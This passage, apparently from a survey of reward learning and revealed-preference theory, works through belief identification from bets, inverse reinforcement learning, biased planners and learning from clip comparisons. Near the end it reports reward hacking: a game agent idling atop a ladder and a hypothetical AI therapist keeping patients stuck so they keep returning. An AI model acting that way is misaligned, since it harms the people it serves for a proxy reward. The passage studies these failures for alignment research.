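The wife's bets would also imply a different probability in a different unit. If the unit were worth $1 when he recovers and $81 when he doesn't, they would imply her true belief of 10%. But an analyst would already have to know her stake to choose that unit.

### Asking about something she has no stake in

Frank Ramsey, who wrote about bets before Savage, proposed starting from an "ethically neutral" event, one the person doesn't care about either way. Baccelli objects that this assumes the problem is already solved, and the wife does care whether her husband recovers. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023; published in *The Review of Economic Studies* in 2026) applies the assumption to a different event, called a proxy. The wife must have no stake in the proxy once she knows whether her husband has recovered.

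Suppose a woman's husband enters a drug trial without knowing it. He has a 50% chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. The analyst offers the woman bets on which one he received. One set of bets counts only if he recovers, and the other only if he doesn't. Within each set, a dollar is worth the same to her whether he had the drug or the placebo, so her stake in his recovery multiplies both sides of the bet by the same amount and cancels out.

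Her bets show that she would think it 80% likely that he had the drug if he recovered, and 40% likely if he didn't. Let x be the chance of recovery she sees for a man in the trial. The two figures have to average out to the known 50%:

0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5

This gives x = 25%. The chance that he both recovers and had the placebo is 0.25 × 0.2, or 5%. Since half of the patients get the placebo, the chance of recovery for someone who got it is 0.05 / 0.5 = 10%. The placebo has no effect, so she also believed his chance of recovery was 10% before anyone mentioned a trial. Once the analyst knows her belief, they can calculate the stake of 81 from her limit of $10,000 for the insurance.

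The calculation assumes that she accepts the 50%, that she thinks the placebo changes nothing, and that she revises her beliefs by the rules of probability. She must also think that the drug makes a difference, because otherwise both of her figures would be 50% and any value of x would fit. If she gave 80% and 60%, for example, no value of x would bring the average down to 50%, so at least one assumption must be false. Even if her figures did fit, an assumption could still be false.

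The assumption that she has no stake in the proxy fails if the drug has lasting side effects, since she would then care which treatment he had even after he recovered. Tsakas says that choices between bets cannot test this assumption, just as they could not test Savage's. Its advantage over Savage's is that the analyst picks the proxy after learning what the person cares about, and can look for one where the assumption is believable. Tsakas compares this to how econometricians choose an instrumental variable, an outside influence that helps them get round a known source of bias.

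If there is no drug trial, the analyst could tell the wife that a doctor has predicted recovery, but that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are pure noise. Whether the doctor is a charlatan then serves as the proxy. This would be easier to arrange than a trial, but a wife who would resent having been fooled has a stake in the answer.

An older approach asks her to imagine a stated chance of recovery. If she imagines 50%, she would pay at most about $1,200 for the policy, which reveals her stake directly. This assumes that people know how they would choose if their beliefs were different. According to *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (2000), a well-known 1983 system of this kind doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because the result depends on an arbitrary choice of the imagined probability. The paper develops a related system that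 does, but its probabilities may differ from Anscombe and Aumann's even when the person's choices look as if utility were constant.

### Choosers who depart from expected utility

Baccelli found that the rescaling trick often fails for people who do not maximise expected utility. In one such model, maxmin expected utility, a person has a range of probabilities for an event and values each bet using the probability least favourable to it. If her range is 40% to 60%, she uses 40% to value a bet on the event and 60% to value a bet against it.

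To rescale her utilities without changing her choices, an analyst must multiply the event's probability by some number a and the probability that it doesn't happen by some number b. The new probabilities must add up to 1 for both bets:

0.4a + 0.6b = 1

0.6a + 0.4b = 1

Only a = b = 1 satisfies both equations, so the analyst cannot replace her probabilities with others. For someone with a single probability of 40%, only the first equation applies, and it has infinitely many solutions.

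Earlier theorists thought that choices could reveal beliefs only when the person could influence the event. Influence helps because a person who tries harder to bring about whatever she has bet on will assign different probabilities under different bets. Baccelli shows that uncertainty about the odds can have the same effect, so influence isn't needed. Both methods assume that a state's effect on utility is the same for every bet. If it varied, each bet would need its own scaling, and her choices would again fail to separate her beliefs from her stakes.

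The method has two drawbacks. The numbers it gives are unique, but the 40% and 60% may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as what she thinks likely, so it is less clear that they measure belief. The method also cannot reveal the beliefs of the wife, who maximises expected utility. Many theorists regard expected utility as the standard of rational choice, so the method fails for the chooser they would call ideal.

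### Tennis serves and known rewards

Economists face the same two unknowns when they study decisions that people make repeatedly over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys their methods alongside those of reward learning. Both fields assume that a person compares actions by their Q-values. An action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the later rewards she expects, and the choice formula turns Q-values into probabilities of choosing each action.

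Choice frequencies therefore reveal only the differences between Q-values. A problem with two situations and two actions has 2 such differences. The unknowns are the rewards, the person's beliefs about what each action leads to, and how much less she values later rewards. There are 11 of them by Rawat and Rust's formula, or 7 given that probabilities must add up to 1.

One approach is to treat the rewards as known. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, who choose where to aim each serve. The economists assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. A serve's Q-value then depends only on how likely the server thinks he is to win after hitting it, so his choices are evidence of what he believes about each serve. The economists also had to restrict the form of those beliefs.

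More often, economists treat the beliefs as known by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's expectations match the real frequencies. To recover the rewards, the economist must also know how much people discount the future and the reward for one "anchor" action in every situation. Lee and colleagues (2026), who studied readers of serial fiction, set the reward for giving up on a story at zero. An economist can work out the Q-value of every action from the anchor and the choice frequencies, then subtract the expected later rewards to get the immediate one.

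If the anchor is wrong, the model still fits the choices perfectly, but its rewards are wrong and it may mispredict how people would respond to a change. Setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its frequency always produces a perfect fit, much as the reward function R_π fitted the umbrella woman's behaviour by rewarding her for whatever she did.

### What several environments add

Observing people in more than one environment can replace the anchor. Suppose a commuter takes the motorway 73% of the time and a back road otherwise, which implies a gap of 1 between the two roads' Q-values. The motorway gets her to work early on 90% of days and the back road on 50%. She may enjoy the motorway itself, with a reward of 1. Or she may be indifferent between the roads and value an early arrival at 2.5, since 2.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 1.

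Roadworks then reduce the motorway's figure to 60%. If she enjoys the motorway for its own sake, she will still take it 73% of the time. If she only wants to be early, the gap shrinks to 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 and she will take it 56% of the time. Rawat and Rust report a general proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two environments identify the rewards, up to a constant, if the consequences of actions differ enough between them.

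This works only if the commuter's beliefs change when the roads do. If she hasn't heard about the roadworks, she will keep choosing as before, and an economist who assumes she knows about them will conclude that she likes motorways for their own sake. An economist who treats her beliefs as unknown learns less from the second environment, because her beliefs about it are unknown too. Even before the roadworks, she would have made the same choices if she had valued an early arrival at 1.25 and believed that the motorway improved her chances by 80 percentage points instead of 40.

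Some uses of the model don't require fully separating beliefs from preferences. Rawat and Rust also cite results showing that some predictions about changed circumstances are the same for every reward function that fits the data.

### Are these assumptions value judgements?

The claim that the wife has no stake in which treatment her husband received is a factual claim about her, not a judgement about how she ought to feel. Choices between bets cannot test it, but a question doesn't become one of values just because one kind of data cannot settle it. An analyst could ask her, or find out whether the drug has side effects.

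"Servers want to win" is also a factual claim, but a less certain one. A server with a sore shoulder may avoid his hardest serve, and another may enjoy hitting aces. The economist, having fixed the reward in advance, would misread both preferences as false beliefs about which serves work. Medical records and interviews could reveal this mistake. A coach who says the second server should care only about winning is making a value judgement. Calling that server's choice of serve an error when he knows the odds requires the same kind of judgement.

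The choice of a constant outcome is harder to classify. Tsakas assumes that the wife has an actual belief. If she does, choosing a unit that gives the wrong probability is a mistake about what she believes. Theorists who treat probabilities as parts of a formula would call the unit a convention, like the choice between miles and kilometres. That view is hard to maintain when somebody like the employer has to act on the probability alone. The wife's bets would lead him to extend the contract if he measured them in dollars, but to end it if he used the unit that allows for her stake.

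## A tempted and misinformed chooser

The wife who insured against her husband's paralysis made no errors, but her choices still did not reveal her beliefs. People who do make errors often make several at once, such as getting the facts wrong and giving in to temptation. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a learner that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and lapses of self-control together. Earlier work had inferred the preferences of people with false beliefs. By adding a systematic bias, this paper became a starting point for reward learning that models particular human errors instead of treating them all as random noise.

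### A reversal on the way to lunch

The bias is hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form means that a person divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of steps until she gets it. Suppose a woman walking to lunch passes a doughnut worth 6 to her and, one step later, reaches a salad worth 10.

| Steps to the doughnut | Doughnut | Salad | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6/4 = 1.5 | 10/5 = 2 | salad |
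| 2 | 6/3 = 2 | 10/4 = 2.5 | salad |
| 1 | 6/2 = 3 | 10/3 = 3.3 | salad |
| 0 | 6/1 = 6 | 10/2 = 5 | doughnut |

She plans to take the salad, but when she reaches the counter she takes the doughnut. A person who discounts at a constant rate never does this, because each step of delay multiplies both values by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

Her route depends on whether she foresees the reversal. A naive planner expects her later self to rank the foods as she does now, so she takes the route past the doughnut and ends up eating it. A sophisticated planner predicts this lapse and weighs the doughnut against a salad she could reach by another route. Suppose a detour avoids the doughnut but puts the salad five steps away instead of four. At the start, that salad is worth 10/6, or about 1.7, and the doughnut is worth 1.5, so she takes the detour. If the detour put the salad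 six steps away, the salad would be worth only about 1.4, and she would knowingly head for the doughnut.

Evans and colleagues placed these planners in a gridworld, a map of square cells, with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice, who is naive, sets out on the shortest route to the café but ends up in the doughnut shop beside it. Her path looks odd whichever food she prefers, because she skipped the café and the other doughnut shop was closer to where she started. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route to the café to stay away from the doughnuts.

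### From a path to its explanations

The learner sees only the path. It considers many possible walkers, each with five characteristics: how much she values each place, what she believes about which places are open, whether she is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount at all, how steeply she discounts, and how random her choices are. The steepness is a number k in the formula 1/(1 + k × delay), which was 1 in the lunch example. The randomness works like β in the choice formula. For each possible walker, the learner calculates how likely she would be to take the observed path, and then applies Bayes' rule:

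P(walker | path) ∝ P(path | walker) × P(walker)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Before seeing the path, the learner treats all values within fixed limits as equally likely.

This is the prior over planners that Armstrong and Mindermann said a learner needs. Evans and colleagues supply it by listing a few kinds of planner that psychologists and economists already use. The list doesn't include a planner who always picks what she likes least, so the learner never considers the degenerate explanations of the umbrella woman.

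From Alice's path, the learner infers that she either acts very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them. This range can be narrow. In the lunch example, where the doughnut is worth 6 and k is 1, the woman's plan shows that the salad is worth more than 7.5 to her, and her lapse shows that it is worth less than 12.

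Beth's path is more ambiguous if the noodle shop is closed and she may not know it. She may have been avoiding temptation or acting at random, or she may have gone for noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. The learner keeps all three explanations and records how they depend on each other. The more confident Beth was that the shop was open, the more likely it is that she wanted noodles. If she knew it was closed, her path is no evidence of whether she wanted noodles.

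In another test, one walker went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by Beth's long route. A learner that allows only for noise would conclude that she prefers doughnuts and went to the café by mistake. The learner in this test gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because a sophisticated planner would take the long route only to avoid being tempted away from a choice she cared about.

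### The human judges

Evans and colleagues checked these conclusions by showing people the same paths. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and saw her choose the café twice before. They then rated several explanations of Alice's or Beth's path, and the highest-rated were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In another experiment, people received no such background and explained the paths in their own words, 31 for Alice and 40 for Beth. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The learner also scored temptation lower, because it fits only a narrow range of values.

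When the walker had doughnuts for two lunches and ate at the café once, 54% of 50 people said that she preferred the café, and the learner was 59% confident that she did. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reported margin of error of 7 points includes an even split, and because the share of people who gave an answer is a different measure from a degree of confidence. Still, if people had simply assumed that she liked best what she chose most often, nearly all of them would have said doughnuts.

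The experiments show that the learner reasons somewhat like people do, which matters only if people are good at this kind of reasoning. Evans and colleagues chose an everyday setting because they think people are good at it there, and they list finding a different standard for judging the learner as a priority for later work. The learner assigns probabilities to a short list of possible people rather than identifying one, which is compatible with the limits that Skalse and Abate later proved for hyperbolic discounters.

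### Errors that reveal more than rational choices

Modelling people's errors can do more than limit the damage those errors cause. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a learner that models the errors correctly can learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one.

Suppose option A is better than option B by either 1 or 2. A rational person picks A every time in both cases, so her choices don't show how big the gap is. A noisy chooser with β at 1 picks A 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 88% if it is 2, so an observer who knows β can tell the cases apart. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems of this kind, rational behaviour reveals nothing about which possible reward is the true one, while noisy behaviour identifies it completely. The tempted woman's choices are informative in a similar way, because someone who didn't discount would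 take the salad whether it was worth 7 or 70.

In their main experiment, Chan and colleagues simulated people in 20 small random worlds, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. They created eight kinds of irrationality by changing parts of an ideal planner's calculation. For example, some simulated people overestimated the chance of good outcomes, some overestimated their control over events, and others looked only a few steps ahead. The observer knew the exact type and strength of the error and inferred the reward from up to 30 actions. For every kind except a distorted perception of gains and losses, there was at least one strength at which the observer learned more than from a rational person. But many other strengths made learning harder, and the statistical comparison used the best strength of each kind, so the result doesn't show that irrationality usually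 helps the observer.

The same effect appeared with a simulated driver merging into traffic, who had one of four possible reward functions. When she planned seven steps ahead, she behaved in much the same way under all four, so the observer gave the true one a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess. When she planned only three steps ahead, she went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed and merged normally otherwise, which raised that probability to about 50%.

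An observer with the wrong model could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour. In one example, a short-sighted walker goes to a nearby reward because she cannot see a larger one farther away. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one. Observers who knew the type of error but not its strength often did better than those who assumed noisy rationality. However, Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 for the comparison, and other researchers have found that fitting β works fairly well for many biases.

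Chan and colleagues explain that they used simulated people because researchers know which model is correct when they wrote the simulation themselves. To check a model of a real person, they would already have to know her reward function. If they inferred it from her behaviour or her own reports, they wouldn't notice a mistake in their assumptions about either. A learner might instead work out the biases from data. Chan and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and gained very little over assuming noise, which Shah's team blamed on their neural network's imprecision.

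The simulations also include a standard of rationality. The rational person discounts future rewards at the rate the environment specifies, which is 1% per step in the random worlds, and anyone who discounts more steeply counts as myopic. But a real person who cares less about the future might have different preferences, and no test of the observer's accuracy would show whether to call her mistaken.

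### The earlier judgement or the later one

The same issue arises with the doughnut. Evans and colleagues define a walker's preferences as her values before discounting, which for the woman at lunch are 10 for the salad and 6 for the doughnut. When she is far from both, the ratio of her discounted values is close to the undiscounted 1.67. A hundred steps from the doughnut, she values the salad about 1.65 times as much as the doughnut, but at the counter she values it only 0.83 times as much. So a learner that treats her discounting as a bias gives priority to the judgement she made from far away over the one she made at the counter. It could instead treat promptness as part of what she values, and then eating the doughnut would not be a mistake.

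There is a good case for the earlier judgement. *Which choices merit deference* describes an approach based on how each choice came about. If being close to a snack makes people impulsive and distance encourages them to reason, most versions of this approach would favour the snack they chose in advance. Many people also endorse their earlier judgement afterwards. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A learner could predict this person's behaviour well and still get their values wrong.

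The case for the later judgement is that the woman knows more at the counter. She can smell the doughnut and feel how hungry she is, which she could only guess at from down the street. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, cite an experiment in which long-time heroin addicts said what they would pay for a dose of a heroin substitute on a future occasion. Those whose craving had just been satisfied offered significantly less than those who were craving it, though all of them knew the drug well and were valuing it for the same occasion. If people away from temptation underestimate how strongly they will want something, the woman's plan to eat salad may rest on a poor forecast.

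Perhaps neither judgement is mistaken. An article on an LSE blog argues that desires for health and for taste are vague, and that there may be several acceptable ways to trade one against the other. On this view, we should presume that both choices are reasonable unless we have a particular reason to suspect an error, such as a false belief. Or the woman may want a certain mixture of the two over time. *Consistencies as meta-preferences* considers someone who wants a certain average amount of company each week, and points out that we could classify this as an inconsistency to remove or as a legitimate preference about an average.

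### Inferring mistakes from bets

Economists have their own version of joint inference. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) propose that economists first make a minimal assumption about preferences, such as that people like money equally whichever way a coin lands, so that bets reveal beliefs. They then compare those beliefs with the true probabilities. If the two differ, they look for a general theory of the mistake and use it to work out preferences elsewhere.

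In an example from their earlier paper, a woman sees three heads in a row and then bets as if tails were due, which is the gambler's fallacy. She chooses a gamble that pays 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails over one that pays 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. This would baffle an economist who assumed her beliefs were correct, since the second gamble gives her more of both fruits on average. But if she thinks the first gamble is more likely to give her oranges, her choice shows that she prefers them. For example, if she thinks tails has a 60% chance and values fruit in proportion to its quantity, an orange must be worth more than 3.5 apples to her. Kőszegi and Rabin say that her behaviour reveals her preferences without implementing them, since the other gamble would give her more oranges on average.

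The method also works for beliefs about oneself. Suppose a person can attach a tiny payment to one of two future options, exercise or television, and collects it only if she later chooses that option. If she always bets on exercise but always watches television, she has overestimated her self-control. Such a bet would distinguish the naive lunch-goer from the sophisticated one. The method is less reliable when people's choices vary, because someone who usually watches television might bet on exercise to give herself an incentive.

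The woman's naivety is therefore a factual error: she predicted that she would eat salad and did not. But her wrong prediction doesn't show that her choice was a mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge this with the case of a pregnant woman who expects to give birth without anaesthetic, and would commit herself to that now, but asks for anaesthetic during labour. Her later choice is better for her if she had underestimated the pain, but her earlier choice is better if she lacked the self-control to carry out what she wanted. They say economists should look for predictions that distinguish these two theories, as they would with any others.

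That is a reasonable approach, but it needs assumptions about when people judge well. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that hungry people understand best what food is worth to hungry people, but that impulsive purchases may be easier to judge from a distance. We would therefore first have to decide whether the chooser wanted the doughnut out of hunger or on impulse.

### The rational agent inside

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise this whole line of work, including Kőszegi and Rabin's. "Preference purification", a label they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, means working out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning and treating that as her real preference. (In a later reply, *'On the Econ within'*, they acknowledged that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach.) They argue that it assumes a perfectly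 rational agent inside a psychological shell, and that the economist tries to recover this agent's wishes by removing the shell. They object that psychology explains the shell, but nobody has explained how the agent inside would form consistent preferences.

Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and access to all published information. He knows exactly how each food would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, and he has the willpower to choose fruit if he concludes that it is better. But he may find that nothing determines how much enjoyment he should give up for better health, and he still has Joe's inclination to take whatever is at the front. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of reasoning that he would violate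 by following that inclination. In that case, removing Joe's errors would not give him a stable preference between cake and fruit.

One defence is that the mind has a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one, and the reflective system could be the rational agent. Infante and colleagues reply that the reflective system evolved later and mostly supports the automatic one, so there is no reason to think it could produce complete and consistent preferences by itself. They also discuss an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, to receive at a set time a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, whatever the delivery time. The time of choosing seems a poor reason for picking a different snack, but we can't tell from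 this whether the apple or the Mars bar was the mistake.

Their criticism has less force against correcting factual errors. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has probably made a mistake, because prices rank the options objectively. Beth's belief about the noodle shop is similar, since anyone can check whether the shop is open. There is no such ranking for salad and doughnut. The criticism is also weaker for the smoker who has already concluded that quitting is better, because greater self-control would let him act on that judgement.

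One defence of purification, *The econ within or the econ above*, distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. It argues that purification needs only structural rationality, so it doesn't have to assume a perfect reasoner inside her. This answers the objection about psychology, but Joe's attitudes could fit together whichever food he ranked first.

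Kőszegi and Rabin reply more broadly that economists who treat every choice as correct also rely on assumptions that choices cannot test. A person who always chooses cake over a painful death might, as far as her choices show, be happiest if someone imposed the death on her without offering the cake. We rule this out by common sense, and they think common sense is no worse a basis for identifying mistakes. They concede that assumptions about mistakes "may implicitly involve value judgments", but say the same of the standard approach. Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, describes a current practice in which the value judgement is easier to see. Economists model welfare separately from the factors that lead people away from it, and these factors sometimes include preferences that the researcher judges "normatively irrelevant".

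Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest version of purification, which they call regularisation. A doctor deciding for an unconscious patient might adjust the patient's inconsistent answers to fit a usable model, without claiming to have found what the patient really wanted. The designer of a lunch recommender could do the same and follow the woman's earlier judgement as a policy. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, ask theorists to state the values behind such decisions. One value is that a person's welfare shouldn't depend on irrelevant features of the situation. Another is that she is the best judge of her own welfare. If distance from the counter counts as irrelevant, these two values conflict, because the first allows only one ranking of doughnut and salad, while the second allows whichever ranking she holds at the time.

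People can supply some of these standards themselves. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, paid participants to say which rules of consistency they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. Participants could reconsider when their choices broke a rule they had picked. Many wanted to follow the standard rules and changed their choices to fit them, which suggests that they themselves saw the conflict as a mistake. A recommender could ask the woman whether she wants her lunch to depend on how close she is to the doughnuts. If she says no, she still has to decide which of her two choices to give up, and her answer may depend on where she is standing when it asks.

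## Comparing clips of behaviour: what the judge expects to happen next

Annotators who train an agent usually have to predict the agent's behaviour, rather than their own as the woman on her way to lunch did. They watch two short clips of the agent and pick the better one, but the clips often stop before the agent has finished its task. An annotator may prefer a clip because she likes what happened in it, or because she expects it to lead to something good. If she misunderstands how the environment works, those expectations will be wrong.

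*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proves that, under two conditions, a learner can recover the judge's goals from her choices between clips even if she is wrong about what will happen next. Its method is perhaps the most plausible candidate for separating goals from beliefs without a value judgement.

### Three ways to score a clip

A clip is a sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, up to a last state s_T. A choice model gives each clip a score to put into the usual choice formula. Three models differ in how they calculate the score, with each sum running over the steps in the clip:

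| Model | Score of a clip |
|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) |
| Cumulative advantage (regret) | Σ [Q\*(s_t, a_t) − V\*(s_t)] |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T) |

The partial return, the most common choice, adds up only the rewards inside the clip. V(s), the value of state s, is the total reward expected from that state onward, and an asterisk marks values for an agent that always takes the best action. Each term of the cumulative advantage is therefore zero for the best action and negative for any other. Regret is the cumulative advantage with the sign reversed. The bootstrapped return is the sum of the rewards in the clip plus the judge's estimate of the last state's value, which may be wrong.

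In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a robot has to reach treasure quickly and receives a reward of −1 for each step. In clip A, the robot takes one step to the left end of the grid, so the partial return is −1. In clip B, it takes two steps towards the treasure on the right, so the partial return is −2. A has the higher partial return, but a judge who thinks the left edge is a dead end would sensibly prefer B. She would prefer A if she thought the grid wrapped around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappeared on the right.

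For illustration, suppose the grid is a row of seven cells. The robot starts in the second cell, and the treasure, worth 10, is in the seventh. The value of each cell is then 10 minus the number of steps from it to the treasure.

| The judge believes | Value where A ends | Value where B ends | Score of A | Score of B | She picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left edge is a dead end | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 3 = 7 | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | B, 88% of the time |
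| The grid wraps around | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 3 = 7 | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 | A, 95% of the time |

The partial return predicts that both judges pick A 73% of the time. The cumulative advantage predicts the same choices as the bootstrapped return here. For the judge who thinks the grid wraps, A's single step is the best available, so it scores 0, while B's two steps score a total of −3.

A learner can draw different conclusions about what the judge wants from the same choices, depending on which of these two models it uses. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that the grid wraps, and the learner knows that it doesn't. A learner that fits the cumulative advantage assumes that she calculated her values correctly, so it can explain her preference for A only by supposing that she wants something on the left. A learner that fits the bootstrapped return can instead assign a high V to the left end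 and leave the reward function unchanged.

### How a learner can tell reward from expectation

The learner can separate r from V because r is added at every step and V only at the end of a clip. If two clips end in the same cell, V cancels. Suppose one clip shows the robot going straight from the second cell to the fourth, and another shows it waiting for one step on the way. The judge picks the direct route 73% of the time whether or not she thinks the grid wraps, so the learner can conclude that each step has a reward of −1. It can then infer V from clips that end in different cells.

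This works because clips show outcomes as well as actions. The wife's choice of insurance depended on how likely she thought her husband was to recover, but a judge who watches the robot reach the treasure doesn't need to estimate how likely it was to get there. For this reason, Marklund and Van Roy suggest that learning from clips may require weaker assumptions than inverse reinforcement learning.

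The learner doesn't recover the judge's beliefs separately from her preferences. V combines what she thinks is likely to happen with how much she would care about it, just as the insurance limit did. But the learner doesn't need to separate the two, because it can plan with r and its own knowledge of the environment.

### The two axioms and the alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy's first axiom concerns what the judge wants in the long run. It requires that some reward function r express her preferences between endless futures, including gambles over them, so that she prefers whichever has the higher expected total reward. (Endless totals can be infinite, so the exact definition compares discounted totals as the discounting becomes negligible.)

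The second axiom connects these preferences to her choices between clips. The judge must have in mind some policy for the agent and some account of how the environment responds. She must prefer one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following from it. She must also imagine that the effects of any single clip eventually fade.

If both axioms hold, the alignment theorem has two parts:

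1. Some pair (r, V) reproduces all her preferences between clips through the bootstrapped return.
2. In every pair that does so, r expresses her preferences between endless futures.

The second part makes the result useful. In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, every reward function fits the behaviour, but here every pair that fits contains a correct reward function.

The pair that Marklund and Van Roy construct in their proof shows why the judge's beliefs need not be correct. Its reward function is r minus the long-run average reward per step that she expects. This average depends on her beliefs, but it is the same in every state. Suppose the goal has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0. From a judge who expects an average of 0.9, the learner obtains 0.1 for the goal and −0.9 elsewhere. From one who expects 0.5, it obtains 0.5 and −0.5. The goal is better by 1 in both cases, and subtracting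 a constant from the reward at every step doesn't change which endless future is best. Her other beliefs affect only V, which the learner can discard.

The axioms also make this compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result. A judge who reliably picked the clip whose future she liked less would violate the second axiom, so the learner never has to consider the explanation with every sign reversed. The theorem holds however wrong the judge is about how the world works and how the agent will behave. It doesn't cover other systematic errors, such as the steep discounting of the woman who gave in to the doughnut. Random errors do no harm if the judge picks her preferred clip more than half the time and the learner sees enough choices.

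The second axiom is a claim about how people judge clips, and a psychologist could test it. It doesn't require anyone to decide which of the judge's desires are good.

### The player who enjoys capturing queens

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the method with chess. A player who wants only to win will often choose clips in which she captures the opponent's queen, because she expects to win from there. Another player might choose the same clips because she enjoys capturing queens.

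With suitable clips, the bootstrapped model can distinguish a player who wants only to win from one who values capturing a queen in itself. Suppose an enemy pawn is about to become a queen. In one clip, the player takes the pawn at once. In the other, she lets it become a queen and then takes the queen. Both clips start and end with the same pieces on the same squares. A player who wants only to win has no reason to prefer either clip, so she picks each half the time. A player for whom capturing a queen is worth 1 in itself picks the second clip 73% of the time. Randomly chosen clips would rarely match this closely, but the learner can combine many less exact comparisons.

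The test works less well if the player's enjoyment depends on what she believes. She may enjoy taking a queen because it makes her feel that she is winning, and stop enjoying it if she learned the capture was a trap. The first axiom rules out a reward that depends on belief, because it allows the reward to depend only on the state and the action. The learner would record a reward for capturing queens and keep using it after someone had corrected her. Hope, suspense and reassurance raise the same problem, since the reassuring medical answer, for example, comforts the annotator only while she believes it.

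The total reward must also be the sum of the rewards at each step. If a third capture gives the player less pleasure than the first, no fixed reward for a capture will fit. A designer can solve this by including the number of earlier captures in the state, but only if the designer knows that this number matters to her. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) points out that people may keep track of a situation differently from the agent, so a learner may have to infer what they track as well as what they reward. Marklund and Van Roy call it a strong assumption that the reward depends on a state the learner observes, but they think it can be relaxed.

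Chess also makes it hard to meet the requirement that a clip's effects fade, since a loss is permanent. One fix is to assume that a new game follows each finished one. Another is to add a fictitious state in which every imagined future ends up, as Marklund and Van Roy do for judges who ignore the future altogether. The theorem would then still hold for the original states.

### When a learner treats means as ends

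Rewarding an agent for capturing queens treats a means as an end, since captures matter only because they usually help it win. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a small mistake of this kind can be disastrous. In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often. If she eats them only for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

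They define a learned reward r̂ as conflating means and ends to degree w if, apart from rescaling,

r̂ = (1 − w) × r + w × V\*

where w is above 0 and at most 1. Their example has three states. The agent waits in a state with a reward of 0, which it can leave only with a small probability at each step. It then passes through an intermediate state that costs 1, reaches a goal worth M, and returns to the waiting state. It may also stay in the intermediate state for as long as it likes.

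Suppose M is 100 and an agent that tries to leave the waiting state succeeds on 1% of steps. Going round the cycle then earns an average of 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1, because that state is close to the goal. Under the learned reward, staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step, while going round the cycle earns only about 1. The agent therefore stays in the intermediate state for ever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst average any policy can have. A learned reward of just 1 for that state would have had the same effect.

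Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to the worst outcome if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. They also prove that ordinary reward learning can produce conflation. Suppose a judge compares single steps from the same state by their bootstrapped return. Her choices depend only on the value of the state each step leads to. A learner that assumes she judges by partial return has no V in its model, so it learns this value as reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

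Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues in which the trained agent stayed at the top of the ladder because the learned reward function rewarded it for being there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI trained on transcripts of their sessions might learn to reward the short abstentions themselves. It could then keep a patient at one minute indefinitely, since a cured patient would stop coming and provide no more reward.

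In all these cases, the goal is hard or impossible to reach repeatedly, but the agent can easily repeat or prolong a step on the way to it. However, the theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition is probably too strict to fit real learned rewards exactly.

### How much data separation takes, and whether people choose this way

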